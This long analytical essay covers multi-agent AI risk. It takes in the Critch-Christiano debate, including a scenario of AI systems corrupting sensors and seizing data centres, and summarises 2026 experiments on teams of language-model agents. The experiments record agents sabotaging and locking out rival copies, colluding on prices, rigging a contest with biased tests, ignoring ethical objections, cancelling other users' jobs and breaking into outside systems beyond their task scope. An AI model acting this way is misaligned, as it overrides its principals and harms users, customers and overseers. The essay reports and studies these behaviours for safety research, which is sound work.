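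The systems learn to keep anything from looking wrong, even a year later. People train other systems to warn of danger, but those systems can always produce a frightening story, so nobody can tell which warnings are real. By the end, machines have disabled or corrupted the sensors and seized the data centres. The records will show good news forever, even though humans are dead or powerless.

Competition also matters in this story, because no country can shut the machines down alone without becoming militarily irrelevant, and each has reliable forecasts showing this. Critch asked Christiano whether each machine was misaligned or only the collection as a whole, and Christiano answered that each one was. Each tries to find plans that people will judge good in hindsight, rather than trying to help them, and each succeeds. The financial adviser, for example, can predict that its client will be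 unhappy to discover the Ponzi scheme, but goes ahead anyway.

Christiano told Critch that intent alignment would be enough to prevent the Production Web, though not every catastrophe involving AI. He also listed other things that could have saved the people in his own story, such as advance deals to avoid the outcome or a competent world government. Both are forms of coordination, so his story does not show that alignment research is the only remedy.

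One commenter thought the practical difference was whether people could control imperfect systems indefinitely through constant vigilance. If they could, Critch's proposals for reducing competition and improving institutions would be very valuable. In Christiano's story, constant vigilance works for a while, until the systems become too complicated for anyone to supervise.

Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter of 14 April 2021 that both stories reasonably described the same plausible disaster. Critch presented it as a failure of coordination and Christiano as a failure of intent alignment. Shah thought each failure made the disaster much more plausible, and that it would no longer seem likely if people fixed either one or made it much less severe. He guessed that technical researchers could do slightly more good by working on intent alignment, but he thought a researcher's own interests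 mattered more than this difference.

Critch agreed that both failures mattered. He told Christiano that the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that solving it required people to be good at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano replied that they broadly agreed.

They still disagreed about where an additional researcher would be most useful. Critch expected large technology companies to keep trying to make their systems do what they wanted, so he preferred that newcomers work on bargaining and shared governance. Christiano answered that few people were working on alignment yet, and that a research field can't expand quickly at the last minute. He also thought many customers would be satisfied with a misaligned system if it appeared to do a good job, so commercial pressure might not make systems safe.

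Christiano noticed a tension in Critch's position as well. Critch had argued that companies would wait for AI systems to become reliable before using them, yet the companies in his story adopt less reliable systems because those are more capable. Critch explained that he meant reliable enough to give the owner a competitive advantage, a much lower standard than reliable enough to preserve humanity. They did not discuss it further, partly because much of the evidence was in companies' confidential plans.

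### The argument over gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues reopened the dispute in 2025, because the failure they describe can also occur when every AI system follows its instructions. A critic on LessWrong answered much as Shulman had. The critic expected people to keep explicit control in almost all cases, so they could vote for a change if society was heading towards catastrophe. If some organisations strayed from their purpose while still obeying the law, the critic argued, AI advisers would make this clear to everyone else, who could go to court. Even if some organisations escaped with their resources, they would probably hold only part of the world's wealth. The critic anticipated the replies that people might not have AI advisers or listen to them, and that institutions might deliberately deceive people to gain power.

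The argument from loyal advisers is weaker against gradual disempowerment than against extinction. In Shulman's account, governments act because their leaders would die with everyone else. In gradual disempowerment, a government may do very well while its citizens lose influence. An honest adviser could tell the government exactly what was happening without giving it any reason to stop. The citizens would need advisers of their own, and courts or elections that still constrained the government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that checks like these would weaken once the state no longer depended on people's work.

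In another discussion, a commenter questioned whether coalitions that protect human values would lose to coalitions that do not. The commenter argued that if researchers had solved alignment, superintelligent systems could coordinate fairly easily, and gave an example from AI 2027, a forecast written as a story. In it, American and Chinese superintelligences jointly design a third system, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce their treaty regardless of any later orders or retraining.

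A story can't show that such a device would be easy to build. Each side would have to confirm that the new system had this purpose, which is itself an alignment problem, and both governments would have to give up the power to change their minds. A treaty between AI systems would also protect ordinary people only if the negotiators had included those people's interests.

### Differences over words and over facts

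Part of the 2021 argument was about terminology. Critch and Christiano agreed that competition could lead boards to accept systems that served people badly, and that a loyal system would not necessarily be good at bargaining. Critch called the result a gradual loss of alignment caused by failed bargaining, while Christiano called it misalignment, and no observation could show which description was correct.

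Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* quotes Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, who described a case that fits several labels at once. A man called Bob knowingly accepts a thriving business in exchange for letting AI systems with strange values take over the distant future. The systems are misaligned, but Bob also misuses them, and the outcome requires both. Calling it misalignment leaves open whether it would be easier to change the systems or to stop Bob from making the bargain.

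The other disagreements are empirical, and different observations would support each side.

| Question | What would support Critch | What would support his critics |
|---|---|---|
| How much does human supervision cost? | Companies that stop checking their AI systems soon outgrow similar companies that continue | The difference is small, and better alignment methods reduce it further |
| Will companies solve alignment for commercial reasons? | Systems that sell well also tell their owners unwelcome facts without being asked | Systems that hide unwelcome facts sell just as well |
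| Will governments act on a shared warning? | Rival governments receive the same credible forecast and keep racing | They agree to limits and can verify that the others comply |
| Can leaders tell when a loyal system is incompetent? | They hand over decisions in areas where its forecasts turn out to be poor | They test its forecasts first and keep the power to overrule it |

Supervision costs are the easiest of these to study now, because companies already differ in how closely they check automated work. A fair comparison would have to follow companies in the same market for several years, since a company that stops checking may grow quickly at first and suffer from its mistakes later. Governments' response to a warning of extinction is much harder to observe in advance. Past arms treaties and climate agreements offer some guidance, though the governments negotiating them had no superintelligent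 advisers.

An experiment could also separate the effects of alignment and competition. Researchers could put the same AI systems into a simulated market, first with strong competition and then with an enforceable agreement to keep human checks. They could then repeat both trials with systems that were more loyal to their principals. The results would support Christiano if the more loyal systems preserved their principals' interests even under strong competition, and Critch if only the agreement did so. The researchers would first have to establish how loyal each system was on its own. Otherwise, they could not tell whether the market or the systems themselves had caused a bad result.

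## Whether alignment carries over from one system to a group

Critch and Christiano argued about hypothetical companies, but by 2026 people were using teams of language-model agents to write software and do research, so researchers could test part of the question directly. They gave the same task to a single copy of a model and to a team of copies, then compared the results. If a group of aligned systems is itself aligned, the team should behave at least as well as the single copy.

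*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to reach it together. In conflict, agents with different goals end up with a result that could be better for at least one of them without being worse for any other, as in wars or the overfishing of a shared lake. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as price-fixing between sellers who are supposed to compete.

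They demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one copy on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, though neither copy was wrong by the rules it had learned. Models without this training failed in 2 of the 40.

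Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems got better at communicating with and predicting each other. They thought conflict and collusion could get worse, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with what people want, and more capable agents pursue their goals more effectively.

### Teams that serve one client

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied single/multi delegation, in which one client gives a task to many agents. In each of its 12 tasks, the client's goal conflicted with ethical conduct. Ten tasks asked for a business proposal, and each resembled a large enforcement case brought by an American federal agency. In one, a regional bank wants to expand and raise its profit margins. Countrywide Financial, a mortgage lender, had pursued the same aim through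 discriminatory lending and paid $335 million to settle.

In the team version, up to 16 agents exchanged emails. Each had a role, such as research director, cost analyst or web-search intern, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and simulated their discussion before writing, which made role-playing alone a less likely explanation for any difference.

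Language models graded every proposal on two scales. The business scale came from consulting competitions and rewarded qualities such as innovation and cost savings. The ethics scale ran from 1 to 7 and had eight parts, including discrimination, cruelty and personal freedom. Shen and colleagues took these parts from the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, so a low score meant a model had departed from its own developer's standard. This avoids deciding that a system must have been misaligned only after seeing a harmful result, a mistake that *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* warns against.

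With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations wrote better business proposals, but the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. Some of this lead came from refusals, because a refused request received a perfect ethics score and single agents refused more often. When an agent in an organisation refused, the other agents stopped emailing it and finished the proposal without it. After Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, the single agent still led by 2.27 points. In a scenario about expanding a social media company, the single agent scored 6.53 and the organisations scored 3.41.

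The automatic grader, a language model, might have given high scores to cautious wording rather than decent advice. To check this, Shen and colleagues asked crowdworkers, who did not know which system had written what, to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if the client carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the crowdworkers gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38, while the grader gave 0.85 and 0.42. The gap between the human ratings was in the same direction but somewhat smaller, and the crowdworkers agreed only moderately with the grader about individual proposals (a correlation of 0.57).

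The other two tasks needed no grader, because Shen and colleagues could run the agents' programs and count the results. In one task, the program recommended 50 news articles and had to attract as many views as possible, using data in which false stories were more popular. In the other, it selected which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The organisations' programs recommended more misinformation and missed more cases of sepsis than the single agents' programs did.

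A newer model, Opus 4.5, allowed Shen and colleagues to ask whether better-aligned parts make a better-aligned group. They fitted the equation

score = β₁·team + β₂·new + β₃·(team × new),

where "team" is 1 for an organisation and 0 for a single agent, and "new" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The effect of working in an organisation is β₁ for the old model and β₁ + β₃ for the new one. If the new model merely behaved better everywhere, β₂ would be positive and the gap would stay the same.

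| Task | Effect of the organisation on ethics, Opus 4.1 | Effect of the organisation on ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The gap between single agents and organisations almost disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks. In the news task, both improved by about 0.21, so the gap did not change. Training individual models better can therefore make a group safer, but a developer can't count on this for any particular task.

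Sonnet 4 showed a gap similar to Opus 4.1's, but OpenAI's models did not show one consistently, even when Shen and colleagues graded them by OpenAI's own published standard. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in organisations, which left little room for a gap. GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly, which made its organisations ineffective.

The transcripts suggest two causes. When a manager divides a task, each agent sees only its own part. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those that prepared financial projections or searched the web usually did not. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters. Of the 50 teams, 37 relied on a language model alone.

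The other cause is that one agent's concerns often did not influence the other agents. Agents ignored emails that raised ethical objections and dropped the objectors from later messages. In one news run, an agent found a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without comment.

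Shen and colleagues sampled 90 organisations with different sizes, roles and lines of communication, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on any of these.

These results are hard to place in Hammond and colleagues' categories. If the shared goal was to do what the client asked, the organisations coordinated better than the single agents. They miscoordinated only if the goal included the standards each copy would have kept on its own. The result could also count as collusion, which Hammond and colleagues define broadly enough to include unwanted cooperation between agents with the same goal.

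### Diffusion of responsibility

Psychologists have long known that a person who sees an emergency is less likely to help when other people are present, an effect they call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for it in teams of AI agents, using five Claude models and new versions of Shen and colleagues' tasks.

In their sepsis task, agents build a program that decides whether to treat or discharge each of 100 patients, 28 of whom have sepsis. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. The safety goal is to catch at least 95 per cent of the sepsis cases, which means treating at least 27 patients. Even if the program chooses perfectly, the bill is then

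27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500,

or $1,445 per patient. The business goal is an average of no more than $1,000, which pays for only 14 treatments and so means missing at least half the cases. The agents know both goals and have to decide which to sacrifice.

The team's project manager divides the program into eight parts and gives one to each of eight coders, who can't message each other. This is again single/multi delegation. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and team about 30 times and compared each team's safety score with that of a single agent using the same model. In the sepsis task, the safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught, and in the news task it is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

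| Model | Change in sepsis safety score, in percentage points | Change in news safety score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, lost the most from teamwork in the sepsis task and the least in the news task. A company that tested it only on news would have missed the problem with sepsis. The sepsis results also count against the hope that agents with a shared goal will fail less often as models improve.

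Responsibility for the whole program can lapse in two ways. Each coder may test only one part, so nobody runs the finished program on real data. Or a coder may notice that the program is sending sepsis patients home but leave it alone because the fault is in someone else's part. Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents did.

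They then estimated how much of the sepsis gap this behaviour explained. On average across the models, a single agent scored 0.241 higher than a team on a scale from 0 to 1. Allowing for whether anyone had tested the program reduced the difference to 0.184, allowing for whether anyone had found harm reduced it further to 0.168, and allowing for whether anyone had tried to fix it reduced it to 0.039. Together, the three behaviours account for (0.241 − 0.039) / 0.241, or 84 per cent, of the gap.

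That percentage probably overstates how complete the explanation is. Most of the reduction comes at the last step, and repairing a program would be expected to make it safer. The language model also had each run's final result when it labelled the transcripts, although it had to quote evidence for every label. In the news task, the same behaviour consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

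Experiments that change how the team works provide better evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues had paired reviewers, fellow coders or the manager approve each piece of work, and tested each arrangement with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None reliably closed the gap. Shen and colleagues had seen a likely reason in their transcripts, where reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. Having a reviewer can also make everyone else less careful, because they expect somebody to be checking.

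A group chat where the coders could warn each other helped Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview somewhat in the sepsis task, but not reliably elsewhere. A warning in a chat does not make anyone responsible for acting on it. The gap remained even when Srinivasan and colleagues told each of the eight coders that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety, as one would expect if each coder could still leave the problem to the other seven.

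In the most reliable solution, the manager wrote a document setting out what safety required of the whole program before dividing the work. It then named one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any file. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams back into the range of single agents, even in their worst runs. In the news task, it brought every model's team within a few points of its single agent, except for Opus 4.6, whose team remained 8 points behind.

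The two parts seem to work differently. Appointing a lead made the team more likely to test the program, find harm and repair it. The document had little effect on any of these steps, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program. A reminder about safety does not explain the whole improvement, because the range for single agents included some with a similar reminder in their instructions.

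They also tried the remedy on consulting proposals. With Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command raised the team's score above the single agent's. For most of the newer models, the gap between the team and the single agent was already small on this task.

Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. In 2026, OpenAI agents working on a security task broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* quotes one agent that noted the attack was outside its intended scope but continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were "doing it". According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, there was no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others. The agents also used attack methods that others had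 posted on a message board. Without a comparison to one agent attempting the same task alone, it is hard to say how much of the behaviour came from the group.

### Separate agents for separate users

The owner of a company project can appoint a safety lead, but independent users who share a resource may have nobody with that authority. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways to serve such users. Either each user has a separate agent and the agents can message each other (multi/multi delegation), or a single coordinator receives everyone's requests (multi/single delegation). In tests of up to five models in 77 scenarios, the separate agents did worse overall than the coordinator in all four settings.

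| Setting and measure | Opus 5: separate agents / coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents / coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% / 64% | 12% / 32% |
| Programmers share a queue before a release: value of merged work, as a share of the best possible | 81% / 92% | 78% / 93% |
| Patients share a clinic's calendar: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% / 84.3% | 65.3% / 74.2% |

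In the fourth setting, groups of users ordered food together or booked a trip. One user made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The computing budget gives the clearest example of a group that stops working as it grows. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had a list of overnight jobs, and the budget did not cover them all. With Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of the agents acted during the night in groups of four, compared with only 10 per cent in groups of 16. The larger groups also spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished.

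The total can be low without a bargaining failure, because the plan that produces the most value overall can leave one researcher with nothing, and that researcher would have no reason to prefer it. But money spent on unfinished jobs helps nobody, so at least some of the loss was a conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense.

The models also differed in how often they stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission. The GPT and Qwen agents did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. An agent that cancels another user's experiment to make room for a more urgent one may improve the group's result, but that user is unlikely to consider the agent aligned.

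In the group orders, many failures occurred because one agent sent the special request to another, which placed the order before reading its messages. The request reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94 per cent of cases, but that agent had read it in only 47 to 67 per cent. More worryingly, agents made claims about people without evidence in over half the runs with Claude models. Paliskara and colleagues used a language model to identify these claims and did not check its judgements against human ones. They also found no proof that these claims caused the poor results.

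No single remedy worked everywhere. Adding a team leader helped with the computing budget, and in groups of four and eight, a leader who ranked jobs by value did better than the coordinator. In the group orders, letting only a leader place the order worked no better than rerunning the scenario. Software that stopped an agent from ordering until it had read its messages worked much better. With Opus 5, 73 per cent of previously failed runs succeeded with this software, compared with 46 per cent in a plain rerun. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5's success rate to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for its coordinator.

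Competing interests can't easily explain all of these results. Some agents had not read a message, and many of those at the clinic knew that a patient's case was urgent but offered a later appointment. The coordinator also saw every request in one place, an advantage unrelated to loyalty.

### Agents that sabotage and agents that drain a reserve

In the settings that Paliskara and colleagues designed, users could compromise. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which compromise was much harder. Three copies of the same model had instructions to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, and none was told about the others. If each instruction had come from a different person, this would have been multi/multi delegation.

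Every model they tested soon assumed that the others were interfering on purpose. The copies locked each other out of their accounts and wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work. One planned to disguise its software as a rival's so that the rival's defences would leave it alone. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a victory by force or were still unsettled after four hours. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, although the strongest models often locked out their rivals first. In this experiment, more capable agents did not make conflict worse overall, although Hammond and colleagues had feared they might.

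The truces raise a different problem, because the agents decided for themselves which principal to disappoint. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their instructions. In one of these runs, the agent using Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. A user on the losing side might have accepted a fair contest, but nobody had asked for one.

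*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) removed the human users. Four copies of a model each ran an imaginary household with solar power, and each was told to keep its own electricity supply going throughout the run. At night, the households could draw on a shared reserve, but they could not communicate. The situation has the structure of multi/multi delegation, but there are no principals whose wishes the agents could go against.

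The reserve refills like a fish population. If it holds S units of energy, has a capacity of K and renews at rate r, it gains

rS(1 − S/K)

each day. The gain is greatest when the reserve is half full, where it equals rK/4. After using their own solar power, the four households together need 11 kilowatt-hours a night. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed the renewal rate so that the largest possible daily gain was above, equal to or below this amount. They then measured how far the reserve fell, on average, below the half-full level, so that 0 means it never fell below and 1 would mean it was always empty.

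| Need divided by largest daily gain | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

The agents preserved the reserve whenever it could meet their needs and overused it whenever it couldn't. In the scarcest condition, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, and nearly all the resulting shortages came in the second half of the run. The largest daily gain in that condition was 9.17 kilowatt-hours, so to avoid this, each household only had to draw about 0.46 kilowatt-hours less than its nightly demand of 10.

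This looks like the two-firm game, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that selfishness alone was not enough to ruin the reserve. They calculated what four selfish but far-sighted households would do. If each valued the next round's electricity at 95 per cent of the present round's, they would preserve the reserve without any agreement. At 90 per cent, they would drain it about as badly as the models did. The models therefore behaved as if they were too impatient to follow their own instructions well.

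An agent-centric researcher could reasonably call this poor planning by each agent. More reasoning helped Gemini, whose average shortfall in the scarcest condition dropped from 0.455 to 0.102, but it made no clear difference to GPT or Grok. The calculations also assumed that each household followed a fixed rule, which is simpler than anything a real group would do. The experiment's 180 runs show that a group can exhaust something it depends on without any agent doing anything that looks harmful in a single round, but not that well-aligned agents with good foresight would do the same.

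### Cooperation at the customer's expense

Agents that collude serve their principals too well, whereas the usual worry is that agents will serve them badly. The Anthropic researchers put three to eight agents in a simulated market, where each sold the same product at the same cost and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Hammond and colleagues describe a real case with much simpler software. After German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, profit margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors.

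Every seller in the simulated market gained and every customer paid more. A seller who wanted profit above all would call the agents aligned, but one who wanted to obey competition law would not, at least when the agents had agreed on prices in writing. The silent price-matching is harder to blame on any one agent. The customers, like the dissenters whom the censor's model exposes, are not principals, so intent alignment alone would not protect them.

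### Better parts or better organisations

Shen and colleagues conclude that combining aligned models does not by default produce an aligned group. Their results support this if the group is held to the standard that a model meets when it works alone. Users of AI teams should therefore test the team as well as the model. The three studies that compared teams with single agents all came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme and tested mainly Claude models, so the size of the problem elsewhere is uncertain.

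None of the experiments shows that the agents were fully aligned to begin with. Opus 4.1, working alone, scored 5.16 out of 7 for its plans to sell more painkillers, which was better than the organisations' 3.42 but still well below the maximum. Agents that sabotage colleagues or invent facts about people have faults of their own, and a group may simply give those faults more opportunity to do harm. Christiano could accept all the results and still argue that systems really trying to help would not have behaved this way.

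The coders in the sepsis task are the hardest case for him. Developers train models to stay within their instructions, for good reasons, and a coder that leaves someone else's module alone may be trying to do what the manager wants. That is good behavior if the coder's principal is the manager, but if its principal is the hospital that will use the program, the coder should say that patients are going to die. Single agents did not face this choice because each did the whole task.

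Both sides of the dispute can find support in the successful remedy, which made another copy of the same model the safety lead without retraining it. Those who trust aligned parts can point out that this copy behaved much as a single agent would once it had the responsibility. For those who study organisations, the evidence is that the same copies missed many more patients under one division of labour than under another, which a test of the model alone could not have predicted.

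The remedy also depends on both the team's structure and its members' alignment. A safety lead that can change any file helps only if it is well aligned, and a badly aligned lead could do more harm than an ordinary coder. Srinivasan and colleagues could test this by repeating the experiment with models that behave poorly on their own, such as GPT-4.1. If the team still improved, structure would deserve more credit than it does on their present results.

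Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, argue that lists of group failures, such as the one by Hammond and colleagues, can't show which rules of interaction cause those failures. To find out, researchers have to change one rule at a time and see whether the failure goes away. The work on safety leads comes close to doing this. Nobody has yet done it with competition and loyalty, the two factors that divide Critch and Christiano.

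The harms in these experiments were also far less severe than extinction. The agents gave bad advice, harmed simulated patients and let imaginary batteries run out, and the researchers could stop a run and start again. The agents had no chance to make people depend on them over many years, as the companies in the Production Web do. Those companies have different owners, so no project manager could appoint a safety lead for all of them. Governments might appoint one through regulation or a treaty, but only if they could agree on what the lead should protect.

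## Whether counting stakeholders answers the social critique

To agree on what such a safety lead should protect, governments would have to turn many parties' wishes into one set of instructions. In Critch and Krueger's scheme, this is delegation by several stakeholders. Sociotechnical researchers also ask whom an AI system serves, so "many stakeholders" may be a technical name for their existing concern. That depends on who counts as a stakeholder and what a stakeholder can demand.

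### Ten research areas scored for survival

The best evidence that Critch meant to include social concerns is his November 2020 essay *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, in which he scored ten established areas of AI research. Two of them, fairness and accountability, are central to the sociotechnical camp. A third, computational social choice, studies algorithms that turn individual preferences into group decisions.

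Critch scored each area out of ten on three criteria. Helpfulness measures how much an area's results are likely to reduce risks as serious as human extinction, even when the people using the results have other aims. Educational value measures how much a researcher already worried about such risks would learn from the area. Neglect measures how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks the world needs, and he estimated it for 2015, 2020 and 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective".

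| Research area | Simplest setting (humans/AI systems) | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015, 2020 and 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of ideal agents) | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 5, 4, 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 5, 1, 0 |
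| Side-effect minimisation | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 8, 6, 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 7, 5, 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 8, 7, 5 |

The three areas that involve several humans average 7 for helpfulness, the four with one human average 4.75, and the three with none average 2. Even interpretability, which ties for first place, scores well partly because of relations between institutions. Critch hoped rival countries would find it easier to sign treaties if they could inspect each other's systems.

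His general argument is about governance demands, his term for public pressure for technology to have or avoid some effect on society. A company can resist such a demand by saying that nobody knows how to meet it. This excuse works if the technique is ten years of research away, but is much weaker if the technique already exists. Researchers who work out how to make a model fairer therefore help establish that the public can make demands of AI companies at all. The public could later demand that AI not drive humanity to extinction.

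Critch also had separate reasons for each area. He hoped fairness research would make engineers notice the society around their inventions, and he thought it unfair to endanger all of humanity without giving everyone a say. He valued social choice because he expected events to move too fast for people to monitor once well-aligned systems were widely sold. Algorithms would then have to hold other algorithms to principles people had agreed on. He didn't want to leave those principles for future AI systems to work out, because people would lose the ability to judge whether the answers were reasonable.

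For accountability, he compared technology companies with drug companies. Companies generally need a certificate to create synthetic viruses, and those with one must follow standard safety procedures and let outsiders check them. By contrast, a technology company in 2020 could develop almost any algorithm in private. Accountability got the lowest educational score of the ten areas because there was so little technical work to learn from.

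All this goes well beyond making machines obedient. But Critch values fairness in the essay for its contribution to survival, as one would expect, since ARCHES, which he co-wrote, considers only extinction. Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan because of her religion. She has been wronged, and her complaint would be just as good if research on such models turned out to make no difference to extinction, though Critch's rating of 6 would then have to fall. Critch notes that most fairness researchers do not have existential safety in mind. He also says that he is no expert in science, technology and society, the academic field closest to the sociotechnical camp, and that he cites little of it.

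### A bet between two owners

One could accept that several stakeholders matter and still doubt that they create a new technical problem. If engineers can learn what one person wants, they can presumably learn what two people want and take an average. The economist John Harsanyi made this idea precise. If U₁ and U₂ measure how much each person values an outcome, the machine maximises w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, and the two people bargain over the weights w₁ and w₂.

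Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved that this formula can fail when the two people hold different beliefs about the world. His standard is Pareto optimality: a policy meets it if no other policy would serve one person better without serving the other worse, with each person judging by their own beliefs. He showed that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some pair of starting weights, the machine responds to each set of observations o by choosing the action that maximises

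w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂].

Here P₁(o) is the probability the first person assigned to those observations, given the machine's actions so far, and E₁[U₁] is the benefit that person would now expect from the action. The machine thus uses each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for them, and multiplies each person's weight by the probability they assigned to what happened.

Suppose two principals start with weights of 0.5, and one gives rain a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. If it rains, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing both by their total of 0.5 makes them add up to 1 again, at 0.9 and 0.1. If it stays dry, the weights are reversed.

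Critch's own example has the same probabilities. Alice and Bob own a robot that must divide a cake, and each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each then expects a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 each would get from half a cake.

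A robot with fixed, equal weights would instead always split the cake, because it would score an even split at 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 and a whole cake for either owner at 0.5 × 30 = 15. Critch proves that every other pair of fixed weights also leaves at least one owner worse off than the bet does. With shifting weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot gives her all of it.

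Harsanyi's formula is the special case in which the owners share the same beliefs, because then their weights never change. A follow-up, *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), restates the result for "principals", and Critch published a further version with Nishant Desai and Stuart Russell in 2018. The result is good evidence that multi/single delegation is more than single/single delegation repeated, since an engineer who had learned both owners' wishes perfectly could still build the wrong robot.

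It is harder to say whether the arrangement is fair. Both owners accept it freely and consider it a good deal. Critch argues that without some such shift, they will pass up an agreement that both prefer. But each owner expects 27 from the bet, for a total of 54, and the cake can never be worth more than 40 to the pair, so at least one of them is badly mistaken. An outsider who thought red and green equally likely would expect each owner to get 0.5 × 30 = 15 from the bet, and would advise them to take half a cake each. The result also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which is reasonable for two stubborn equals but less so if one of them is badly informed.

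Small differences in knowledge can also add up. Imagine that a hospital and a patients' group share control of a triage system equally. Every day the hospital gives a 60 per cent chance that the ward will fill up, the patients' group gives 50 per cent, and neither ever changes its forecast. Over a year, the ward fills up on 219 days out of 365, which is exactly 60 per cent. The hospital's weight is then larger than the patients' by a factor of

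(0.6/0.5)²¹⁹ × (0.4/0.5)¹⁴⁶ ≈ 1,555,

so it has more than 99.9 per cent of the total. If the patients' group learned from experience, its forecasts would approach the hospital's and the weights would settle down, but it would not recover what it had already lost. The patients still need treatment as much as they did at the start of the year. Their weight fell because the hospital has better records.

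The formula also doesn't specify how to set the starting weights. Critch points out that a machine serving only the first player is Pareto optimal too, though no second player would agree to it. In practice, the weights would depend on bargaining, and therefore on what each side could get by walking away. A country that could build its own system can demand more than one that couldn't, and either may exaggerate how well it would manage alone. Because the formula multiplies weights by probabilities, anyone who starts with a weight of zero never gains influence over the machine, however accurate her forecasts and however much the machine affects her.

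Critch wanted two nations to share one AI system when they might otherwise race to build rival ones. He saw little point in discussing whose values a shared system should serve if its terms were so unattractive that nobody would build it. This is a good reason to satisfy those who could build a rival system, but it gives no reason to satisfy those who could not.

### Three departments and no winner

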